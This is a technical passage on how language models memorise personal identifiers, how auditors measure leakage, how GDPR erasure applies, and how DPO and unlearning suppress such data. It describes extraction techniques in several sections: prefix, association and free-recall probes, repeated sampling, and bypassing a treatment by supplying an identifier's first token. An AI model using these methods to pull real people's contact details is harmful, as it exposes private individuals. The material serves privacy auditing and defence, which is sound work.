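# Preference optimisation and unlearning as defences against memorised personal data in language models, and their limits

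## Personal data inside a language model, and what removing it would mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its predictions fit a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. That writing contains identifiers, which are pieces of personal data that point to a person, such as names, home addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and insurance numbers. The weights store some of these in a form that the model can reproduce. Preference optimisation and unlearning are two kinds of further training that developers apply to a finished model to stop it from reproducing them. Preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and unlearning lowers the probability of chosen records. Both cost far less than building the model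 again, but it is hard to tell whether they have removed the data from the weights or only made it more difficult to extract.

### How training stores an identifier

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a group of digits. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

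$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

To generate text, the software either takes the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draws tokens at random in proportion to their probability (sampling). In training, the correct next token is the one that follows in the text, and the loss at that position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

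For most text, the loss falls because the model learns regularities that hold across many documents, such as grammar, common phrases and widely repeated facts. These regularities do not help it predict a person's phone number. If the last three digits form one token, a model that has learned only general regularities gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 1,000, for a loss of 6.9. The loss can approach zero only if the weights encode the link between this person and these digits. Memorisation is the storage of specific training text in a model's weights, so that the model can reproduce the text rather than merely guess it.

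A model can produce an email address made of a first name, a surname and an employer's domain without having seen it in training, so a correct address doesn't prove memorisation. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) question how much of the leakage reported in the literature is memorisation, since the prompt often contains strong cues to the answer.

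Extraction means getting a model to output memorised data by choosing the prompt, the decoding method or further training. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known early demonstration, an attack on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The researchers generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each and picked out 1,800 to which GPT-2 gave an abnormally high likelihood, for instance one much higher than a smaller model gave. Of these, 604 contained text copied verbatim from the training set, and about 13% of the memorised examples included names or contact details of people or companies. One included the work address, email, phone and fax number of a man whose details appeared on only six web pages. The 604 can't be used to calculate an overall leakage rate, because the team had selected the 1,800 samples as likely to contain memorised text.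 For GPT-2's output as a whole, they conservatively estimated that at least 0.1% of generations contained long copied strings.

Current models are much larger and have had training meant to make them decline such requests. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested three of them on the Enron corpus, a public collection of workplace emails. They discarded every address that followed an obvious pattern from the owner's name, drew 200 of the remaining name-and-address pairs, and asked for each address in several phrasings. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, gave 31 of the 200 addresses exactly (15.5%). Qwen3.5-397B gave 10, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B gave one. The same requests for 100 invented people with invented addresses recovered none, which suggests that DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled the 31 addresses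 rather than guessing them.

The ranking by size is less certain because part of the gap may reflect differences in refusal rates. Qwen3-8B refused 86% of these requests and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 9%. Zhang and Mireshghallah also warn that a model may still contain an identifier that is missing from its ordinary outputs.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and adapters

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on much smaller datasets, such as example instructions with good answers, or a client's own documents. Fine-tuning causes memorisation too. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines personal data that appears only in the inputs of the fine-tuning examples, where the task never requires the model to repeat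 it.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. They freeze a weight matrix $W$, train two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and add their product to $W$, so that the model runs on $W + BA$. If $W$ measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, in which $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, has 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

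Because $W$ does not change, a developer who trains a privacy treatment as an adapter and distributes it as a separate file lets anyone recover the untreated model by leaving that file out.

### Why deleting the records is seldom enough

The obvious remedy is to delete a person's records from the training data and train again. For a large model, pretraining occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months. The developer must then repeat all the later training stages and the safety and quality tests, since the result is a new model. Requests for erasure arrive one at a time. A developer could collect them and retrain once a year, but the old model would stay in use with the data still in it until then.

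Personal data is easier to remove if it entered the model only during fine-tuning. For example, if a hospital fine-tuned an adapter on its own letters, and those letters were never in the pretraining data, it can discard the adapter and train another on the corrected dataset, which is a small job. The first step in removing personal data from a model should therefore be to find out at which stage of training it entered.

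Cleaning the data before training is worthwhile and catches a good deal of personal data. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* for consultation. The draft recommends syntax filters and, where feasible, replacing real data with synthetic data or pseudonyms. A syntax filter finds strings shaped like an email address or a phone number. It has much less of a pattern to match in a surname, a street named in passing, or a number written out in words.

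Some cases require judgement about meaning. Wallace and colleagues give the example of deleting a private person's details while keeping the biography of a US president. Filtering also cannot account for a person who objects after training has finished. The EDPB lists later-stage measures against memorisation and regurgitation as additional safeguards, which suggests it does not expect cleaning to catch everything.

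Differential privacy and output filters are alternatives to modifying a trained model. Differential privacy limits each record's influence during training and adds random noise, so that if any one record had been left out, training would have been almost as likely, within a stated bound, to produce the same model. Output filters check each answer before it reaches the user and block or mask any identifiers in it, without changing the model's weights.

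Wallace and colleagues doubted in 2021 that differential privacy would solve the problem for web text. Its guarantee covers a single record, but one person's details may be spread over many pages, which may also contain other people's details. To protect that person, a developer would first have to group those pages into one record, and it was unclear how to do that at scale. An output filter works only when people use the model through it, so it doesn't help once the weights are public.

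### Suppression and removal

An unlearning method starts from two sets of data. The forget set holds the records the model should lose, and the retain set holds data on which its behaviour should stay the same. The standard for judging the result is the retrained model, a model trained again without the forget set.

Suppression makes a model less likely to output data, whether or not the weights still encode it. An auditor tests for suppression by comparing the model before and after treatment. Removal leaves the model with no more information about the data than a model never trained on it. To test for removal, an auditor compares the treated model with one retrained without the data, covering everything that someone could examine, including probabilities and weights as well as finished answers. Two retrained models will differ slightly because training involves chance, for example in the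 starting weights and the order of the data. Strictly, then, a record has been removed if the treated model falls within the range that retraining could have produced.

An example with an invented person, phone number and probabilities shows the difference. Suppose the training data contained a contact line for Marta Ilves with the number 020 7946 0318, whose last three digits are a single token. An auditor gives each model the line up to that token and reads off the probabilities of the 1,000 possible three-digit endings.

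| | Original model | Treated model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true ending, 318 | 0.90 | 0.02 | about 0.001 |
| Rank of 318 among the 1,000 endings | first | second | anywhere |
| Result of greedy decoding | the real number | a wrong number | almost certainly a wrong number |
| Chance that 100 random samples include the real number | practically 100% | 87% | about 10% |

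The treatment worked by the usual check, which looks at one greedy answer. It also suppressed the true ending, making it 45 times less likely than before. But the treated model fails the test of removal because the true ending is still 20 times more likely than in the retrained model. A person who can read the probabilities has two candidates to try instead of a thousand.

Pushing the probability further down would not necessarily help. If 318 fell to one in a billion while the other 999 endings stayed near one in a thousand, the real number would stand out as by far the least likely ending, which would not happen in a retrained model. Removal aims to make the true ending unremarkable, so a treatment that only lowers its probability can overshoot.

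Under this standard, removal is relative to the forget set. If a developer deletes one page containing the number but overlooks five others, the model may still memorise the number when retrained. Removal also does not guarantee that the identifier will never appear. If an email address can be inferred from its owner's name and employer, the retrained model may well produce it, and a treated model that does the same still meets the standard.

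The standard is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires the training run that the developer wanted to avoid. Researchers can do that run for small models and for fine-tuning data. For a large pretrained model, an auditor has to use substitutes, such as the invented people and addresses in Zhang and Mireshghallah's test, which indicate how a model responds to data it was never trained on.

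### The legal duty to erase

In the European Union, the duty to erase personal data comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Right of deletion*, a page by the Agencia Tributaria (the Spanish tax agency), reproduces Article 17(1), which requires a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) to erase a person's data without undue delay if any of several grounds applies. These include that the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose, or that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis exists. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions, including freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and public health.

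Article 17 of the GDPR does not mention models. Whether it applies to a model's weights depends on whether they count as personal data. The main guidance on that question is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concludes that a trained model is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in mathematical form, and still be obtainable.

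A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant. The first is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic means. The second is that queries could reveal such data, whether or not the user intended it. The assessment covers all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide case by case, based on evidence from the controller. A model designed to answer with personal data from its training set cannot count as anonymous.

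The treated model in the phone-number example would be hard to call anonymous under this test, because a hundred samples would probably include the real number. Still, the legal test differs from the technical standard. The EDPB asks how likely extraction is by reasonable means, and does not require the model to match a retrained one. Very thorough suppression might therefore satisfy a regulator even if the data has not been removed. A model from which one person's data has been fully removed may still hold a lot of data about other people, in which case it is not anonymous. Whether a model is anonymous matters because, in the EDPB's view, the GDPR would not apply to operating it if the controller can demonstrate that this involves no processing of personal data.

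As of early December 2026, Article 17 and the opinion both stand. In February, the Board and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions still relied on the opinion (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The standard for anonymity may change soon, because the opinion refers regulators to the Board's most recent guidance on anonymisation, and the consultation on a new draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), closed on 30 October.

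The statute may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which includes a rule for special categories of data, such as health data, that end up in AI training sets or models despite precautions. According to the wording reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), the controller would have to remove such data or, if removal took disproportionate effort, protect them from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties. In the terms used here, that fallback is suppression. The Commission's main example of disproportionate effort, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is having to re-engineer a model to remove data it has memorised.

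The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), it keeps a fallback of this kind for cases where deletion is technically impossible. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reports that it also leaves the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged, although the Commission had wanted to narrow it. None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can begin only then. Even if the final law keeps the fallback, it covers only special categories of data, so it would not permit a developer to suppress an ordinary phone number, like the one in the example, without deleting it.

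## Measuring what the model has memorised before treating it

To show that a treatment has suppressed an identifier, a developer has to know how easily the model produced it beforehand, so the work starts with an audit of the untreated model. The auditor chooses identifiers, writes prompts that might elicit them (probes), fixes the decoding method, adds controls that show how often the model would be right by chance, and records the results as a baseline. Any of these choices can change the measured leakage severalfold, so the audit after treatment has to repeat them exactly.

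### Choosing the identifiers

The best source of test cases is the training data, because it holds both the right answers and the text around them. Software can find candidates by their format, but someone has to check them. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) wrote detectors for email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on a network) and US phone numbers, and ran them on the Pile, the public collection of 383 billion tokens behind the Pythia family of open models. Only about three in ten of the strings their phone detectors flagged were phone numbers. Some false matches come from ten-digit constants in computer code, such as 2147483647, which begins with the Dallas area code. Names have no fixed format, so finding them takes either human labelling or a language model and a manual check.

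The auditor should sample each type of identifier separately and note how often each one occurs in the training data. It also helps to keep some identifiers out of the treatment's training data, because without them the second audit can't show whether the effect extends beyond the treated records. The finished list of identifiers is itself personal data, so Zhang and Mireshghallah published only total counts.

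### Probes and scores

The true-prefix test gives the model the exact training text that preceded an identifier and checks whether the model completes it. Let $c$ be that text and $s$ the identifier, with a length of $N$ tokens. In the definition used by *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study from Munich, $s$ is extractable if

$$s = \underset{s' : |s'| = N}{\arg\max}\; f_\theta(s' \mid c)$$

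where $f_\theta(s' \mid c)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the continuation $s'$. In other words, the identifier must be the most probable of all continuations of its length. Nobody can score every possible continuation, so auditors use greedy decoding as an approximation. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a framework for privacy audits, calls completion of this kind the most widely used measure of memorisation in both industry and academia.

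In the Munich data, success rose sharply as the prefix grew from 25 to 50 tokens, but rose little beyond that. Subramani and colleagues used prefixes of up to 80 tokens, and other studies use 100.

A variant of the test adds the identifier's first character to the prefix. After a greeting such as "Dear Ms", hundreds of surnames are plausible, and a memorised one may not rank first until its initial rules out those ranked above it. *Leak@k* (2025) illustrates the same effect with whole tokens. Once the model has the first token of a sensitive answer, it becomes much more confident about the rest. But the extra character also makes guessing easier. In the Munich study, it raised the number of correct names from 1 to 25 for a small model that had never seen the private hospital letters.

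In the association test, the auditor gives the model only a person's name and asks for the identifier. This is closer to what a stranger could do, since it needs no access to the training text. The result depends heavily on wording, so the auditor should try several phrasings. Free recall is even more open: the auditor asks the model to list any identifiers it can. Zhang and Mireshghallah used free recall to get 50 real Enron addresses from DeepSeek-V3.1, and 82% of the addresses it listed were genuine.

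All these tests check for one right answer. A model given one patient's letter may instead produce another patient's name, which is also a leak. Cross-memorisation counts these cases by comparing each output with every identifier of the same type in the dataset. However, common names can match by chance. The small model in the Munich study produced 1,940 matches before fine-tuning on the letters and 1,604 afterwards, but the number of distinct names rose from 719 to 1,334. An auditor should therefore report distinct identifiers as well as total matches.

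It is reasonable to treat the true-prefix test as a lower bound, since nobody can try every prompt. The Munich researchers treat it as one because adding an instruction to the same prefix raised the number of distinct names in the cross-memorisation count more than tenfold. But the rise was just as large in the model that had never seen the letters, so the extra matches are weak evidence of memorisation.

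An auditor who can read the model's probabilities does not have to settle for a yes or a no. The log-likelihood score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the identifier's tokens $s_1, \dots, s_N$, each time assuming that the earlier ones are in place:

$$\log f_\theta(s \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(s_t \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

In the example of Marta Ilves's phone number, where only the last token was in question, the score is −0.1 for the original model, −3.9 for the treated model and about −6.9 for the retrained one. Dividing the score by the number of tokens makes long and short identifiers easier to compare.

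### What the Pythia models completed

Subramani and colleagues applied the true-prefix test, with greedy decoding, to 483 identifiers they had checked by hand. Pythia-6.9B completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest model they tested, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7%. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages they published for each type of identifier.

| Identifier | Tested | Completed by Pythia-6.9B | Rate, 6.9B | Rate, 160M |
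|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 42 | 19.6% | 2.3% |
| IP addresses | 127 | 18 | 14.2% | 4.7% |
| US phone numbers | 61 | 2 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| US phone numbers with +1 | 81 | 4 | 4.9% | 1.2% |

The gap between emails and phone numbers is too large to be explained by sampling error. With six completions out of 142, the true rate for phone numbers could plausibly be between 2% and 9%, while the range for emails is about 15% to 25%. With so few phone number completions, a drop from six to three after treatment would be weak evidence that the treatment worked.

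The overall figure of 13.6% depends on the mix of identifier types in the sample. Emails make up 44% of the sample, but the researchers estimate that they make up almost three quarters of the identifiers their detectors can find in the Pile. A single leakage rate for "personal data" therefore means little without a breakdown by type.

Exact matching also misses partial leaks, such as a correct area code, which can show roughly where someone lives. Pythia-6.9B gave the right area code for 20% of the phone numbers without a country code, six times as often as it gave the whole number.

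The 13.6% could be too low, because greedy decoding may have missed identifiers that the model had memorised, or too high, because some of the 66 completions may not have come from memory.

### What greedy decoding misses

Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, which makes results easy to reproduce, and according to *Leak@k* most evaluations of unlearning still rely on it. But it follows only one path through the possible outputs. The treated model in the phone-number example gave the true ending a probability of 2% and ranked it second. Greedy decoding will never produce that ending, however often the auditor repeats the test. Sampling will. If $p_s$ is the chance that one random draw yields the identifier, the chance that at least one of $n$ draws does so is

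$$1 - (1 - p_s)^n$$

With $p_s = 0.02$ and 32 draws, the number used in the Munich study, the chance that at least one draw reveals the memorised data is 48%. Reaching 50% takes 35 draws, and reaching 90% takes 114. Someone looking for a phone number can easily make that many attempts and check the candidates by calling them.

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) proposed reporting extraction as the chance of success within a given number of draws. They describe a 50-token passage from the training data of Pythia-12B. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens, then chose a wrong token because the correct one ranked second, and did not return to the passage. Yet the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage in a single random draw.

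Greedy decoding often misses memorised text that repeated sampling can extract. Of 10,000 email passages from the Enron corpus, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia-2.8B, while repeated sampling extracted up to 9.04%. For Pythia-12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly: Pythia-1B leaked more than GPT-Neo-1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling. The passages were 50 tokens long, so the ratios may not carry over to single identifiers such as names or phone numbers.

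Greedy decoding can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. Suppose an identifier has ten tokens, and each is the model's top choice with a probability of 0.6. Greedy decoding produces the identifier every time, but random sampling produces it only 0.6% of the time. For Pythia-2.8B, Hayes and colleagues needed more than 17 samples per passage before the share of passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing exceeded the share extracted by greedy decoding.

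An auditor with access to the probabilities can compute $p_s$ in one pass through the model, without drawing samples, because it is the exponential of the log-likelihood score. Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages and found that the formula predicted the results well. Sampling is necessary only when the auditor can see just the generated text.

The sampling settings change $p_s$, so they belong in the record. The software divides the logits by the temperature, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Top-$k$ sampling discards all but the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, and greedy decoding is the case where $k$ is 1. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a probability-based measure should miss fewer cases of memorisation than greedy decoding.

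The auditor also has to decide how small a probability still counts as extraction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) cites a minimum of 0.001, which earlier work had validated for top-$k$ sampling with $k$ at 40, and describes it as very conservative. It may be conservative for long passages, which a model will hardly ever produce by chance. But a model that has memorised nothing about Marta Ilves still gives the last three digits of her number a probability of about 0.001, so the auditor has to use controls to set the threshold for short identifiers.

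### When a correct answer is only a guess

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* tests how far guessing explains correct answers. Luo and colleagues used three multilingual models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, all trained on the public web corpus mC4. They took nearly 49,000 records from mC4, each with a name, an email address and a phone number, across 32 languages. They ran the true-prefix test with the 100 preceding tokens, and the association test in six phrasings, three of which also supplied the person's other identifier. Both tests used greedy decoding.

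For each prompt they measured how much of the answer was already in it. The cue score is the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt $c$ and the identifier $s$ share, divided by the length of the identifier:

$$\text{cue}(s, c) = \frac{\text{LCS}(s, c)}{|s|}$$

Suppose the text before Marta Ilves's phone number, 020 7946 0318, includes her fax number, 020 7946 0317. Ten of the eleven digits are in the prompt, and the cue score is 0.91. For emails, the researchers scored the parts before and after the @ sign separately and averaged them by length. The true-prefix test gave these results:

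| Model | Emails completed | Phone numbers completed | Mean cue score, emails (completed / missed) | Mean cue score, phones (completed / missed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.85 / 0.18 |
| 1.3B | 364 (0.75%) | 91 (0.19%) | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.18 |
| 560M | 111 (0.23%) | 17 (0.03%) | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.89 / 0.18 |

When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with a cue score below 0.5, the completion rate fell almost to zero in every language. Half of the 118 phone numbers were French, from pages with many nearly identical numbers. For the largest model, the completions that still counted include a Belarusian email address with a cue score of 0, an English phone number at 0.20 and a Swedish one at 0.33. At least 3 of 645 completions therefore scored below 0.5, and perhaps a few more did, since the results for most languages are averages.

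A high cue score doesn't prove that the model guessed, because it may have memorised an address that it could also have guessed. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on 16,826 sets that were absent from the training data. At any given cue score, the model completed identifiers it had never seen about as often as those from its training data. The log-likelihood score also rose with the cue score for both seen and unseen identifiers, so a high value is evidence of memorisation only when the cues are weak.

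The association test produced even less. Across all six phrasings, the 13B model gave 172 correct email addresses (0.06% of prompts). Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly close to the owner's name. The model also gave 12 correct phone numbers, all in Russian and all for people whose email address contained the same digits.

In free recall, the same model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, about 0.3% of what it generated in each case. Luo and colleagues call this negligible, but cues can't explain the matches because these prompts contained none. Some matches may be due to chance, given how many phone numbers a web corpus contains, and testing a model trained on other text would show how many to expect by chance. The team also tried eight membership inference methods, which use a model's confidence to judge whether a text was in its training data, and these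 did little better than random guessing.

Language models can memorise more personal data than the study's results suggest. The models it tested are small by current standards, and greedy decoding in the targeted tests would have missed an identifier with a 2% chance per draw. In the same study, GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, completed 333 Enron addresses, and the gap in cue scores between completed and missed addresses was smaller (0.77 against 0.55). DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, completed 31 of 200 addresses after Zhang and Mireshghallah had discarded the obvious patterns, which suggests far more memorisation. The study of smaller models does show that guesses can account for almost all of a raw completion rate. Subramani and colleagues did not measure cues, so some of the 42 emails that Pythia-6.9B completed may be guesses of this kind. A model can't work out an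 IP address from a name, but it may have copied one from an earlier line of the prefix.

A model that correctly guesses someone's personal data can do that person the same harm as one that has memorised it. Guessed and memorised data still need to be counted separately, because even a model retrained without the memorised records would make the same guesses. If a baseline includes many guessable addresses, a treatment would appear to have failed even if it removed every memorised record.

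### Controls

The most informative control is a model that was not trained on the data. For identifiers that entered during fine-tuning, the developer already has the model from before fine-tuning. Pretraining data is harder because it requires training a second model from scratch. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides such pairs for research, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with insertions, including biographies that list details such as names, birthdays and ID codes. The team randomly assigned each item to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after deleting any web documents that matched. Any difference between the two models on a given biography is therefore due to the insertion, and the items inserted zero times are a further control within the same model.

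Large commercial models usually have no such twin, so auditors use invented decoys instead, like the 100 people in Zhang and Mireshghallah's test. None of the decoy addresses occurred in the corpus, so a correct answer could only have been a guess, and the test produced no correct answers.

Zero out of 100 decoys is compatible with a true guessing rate of up to 3%. DeepSeek-V3.1's 15.5% is well above that, but Qwen3-8B's single address out of 200 (0.5%) is below it and could have been a guess. Ruling out a guessing rate of 1% would take about 300 decoys.

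Decoys should also be as easy to guess as the real identifiers. Zhang and Mireshghallah made theirs by combining a fragment of a name with a two-digit number, which is hard to guess. They excluded real addresses that exactly matched one of six patterns, such as first name, dot, surname. An address that departs slightly from a pattern, say by adding an initial, would pass that filter and still be easier to guess than a decoy. An auditor can correct for this by giving the decoys the same formats as the real addresses, or by reporting results separately for identifiers with low cue scores.

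Refusals should be counted separately, because a treatment that makes them more common will lower measured leakage even though the weights may hold as much memorised data as before.

### What a baseline report must contain

- The exact version of the model, including any adapters.
- The source of the identifiers, how many there are of each type, how often each occurs in the training data, and which ones the treatment will not touch.
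- The probes, with the prefix length and the number of phrasings.
- The decoding method, with the temperature, any top-$k$ limit, the number of draws per prompt and the maximum length of the output.
- Results for each type as counts out of a total, with distinct identifiers listed separately, and the log-likelihood of every identifier where the auditor can compute it.
- The same results for decoys, for identifiers with low cue scores and, if one exists, for a model that never saw the data.
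- The refusal rate, and scores on ordinary tasks against which to measure any later damage.

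## Training on preference pairs so that the model withholds personal data

After recording the baseline, the developer can train the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where one answer withholds an identifier and the other reveals it, so that the model learns to favour the first. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to fit a model to human preferences. Developers had previously trained a second model to predict which answers people would like, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the second model scored highly. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss. It needs only the pairs and a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct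 Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, call DPO a standard method and note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service supports it for GPT-4.1 models.

### The loss and its gradient

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). The loss depends on how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Call this quantity the margin:

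$$M = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma(\beta M) \right]$$

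where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses.

The formula comes from the older method. Reinforcement learning looks for the model with the highest average reward $r(x, y)$, minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The solution to that problem is

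$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this for the reward, which gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. They then assumed, as earlier work had, that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. Both rewards contain the same $Z(x)$ term, so it cancels and leaves $\sigma(\beta M)$, whose negative logarithm is the DPO loss for that pair. A privacy treatment doesn't require anyone to collect opinions, because the developer simply decides that the withholding answer always wins.

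For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta M) \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \right]$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so each step pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$ scales this push. At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so $M$ is 0 and the factor is one half. The factor shrinks towards zero as the margin $M$ grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model's output could degenerate.

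### A worked pair

Log-probabilities based on natural logarithms are measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7. Suppose the preferred answer is a line of text with a phone number masked, and the rejected answer is the same line with the number in it. After some training, the masked line has gained 5 nats, which makes it about 150 times more likely, and the original line has lost 20 nats, which makes it about 485 million times less likely. The margin is the difference between these two changes, 25 nats.

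| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta M$ | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Loss (0.69 at the start) | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Share of the initial push that remains | 15% | 88% |
| Margin at which only 5% of the push remains | 37 nats | 366 nats |

With β at 0.1, the pair has almost no further effect on training, while with β at 0.01, its effect has barely begun to weaken. This helps explain why a small β produces stronger suppression. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, the Munich study, needed a β of 0.01 to achieve adequate masking.

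Each percentage is a share of that run's own starting push. β also multiplies the whole gradient, so the run with the smaller β starts with a push ten times weaker, and under plain gradient descent its push would still be weaker at a margin of 25. But many developers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This largely cancels the constant factor of β, so the main remaining difference between the runs is how soon the push fades.

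The loss depends only on each answer's total log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens. In a masked pair the two texts are identical up to the identifier, so the shared tokens cancel out of the margin. The 20 nats can come from any of the tokens after that point, or from the number's first token alone. The first token is the most likely source, because the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to a token's own logit is $1 - p$. Suppose the model gives the number's first token a probability of 0.3 and each later token, given the ones before it, a probability of 0.99. The gradient on the first token's logit is then 70 times as large as on each of the others. The model could therefore learn to almost never produce the first token, yet still complete the number when given that token. The variant of the true-prefix test that supplies an identifier's first character is useful for detecting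 this, since it may get the model past the one token that training changed.

### Three ways to build the pairs

The pairs determine what the model learns to do instead of giving the identifier. These examples use Marta Ilves, the invented person whose phone number appeared earlier.

| Design | Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked text | The text that precedes her contact line | The line with a placeholder for the number | The line with the number |
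| Refusal | A question asking for her number | A refusal, or "I don't know" | The number |
| Non-disclosing reply | A request for help in reaching her | Advice to contact her employer's front desk | Advice to ring her, with the number |

Software can build these pairs from any text in which it has found the identifiers. In the Munich study, a 150-token window moved through the fine-tuning documents to find places where at least two identifiers occurred in the next 20 tokens. The window supplied the context, the 20 tokens with every identifier masked became the preferred answer, and the same 20 tokens unmasked became the rejected one. The model also had a standing instruction to withhold all personal data. This produced 1,489 pairs from synthetic financial documents and 5,636 from hospital letters.

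A model trained this way learns to replace identifiers with placeholders when it continues a document. Its training examples include no questions and no passages with only one identifier. They also always include the instruction, which someone running the model themselves can leave out. An audit should cover all three situations.

In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this design on facts about real people. They wrote 20 questions and answers for each of 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages, and kept the 466 people for whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct already answered at least 80% of the questions correctly. They chose a tenth of these as the people to protect. They trained on half of each person's questions and tested on the other half, so the results show whether the effect extends to new questions about the same person. For DPO, with β at 0.1, the training pairs marked "I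 don't know" as preferred over the correct answer. Two other treatments fine-tuned the model on refusals without using pairs.

| Treatment | Fall in accuracy on protected people | Accuracy kept on other people | Average score on five general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 62.5 |
| DPO, without retain data | 25% | 72% | 37.4 |
| DPO, with retain data | 32% | 81% | 59.3 |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know", with retain data | 90% | 61% | 60.0 |
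| Fine-tuning on refusals that name the person, with retain data | 81% | 76% | 61.4 |

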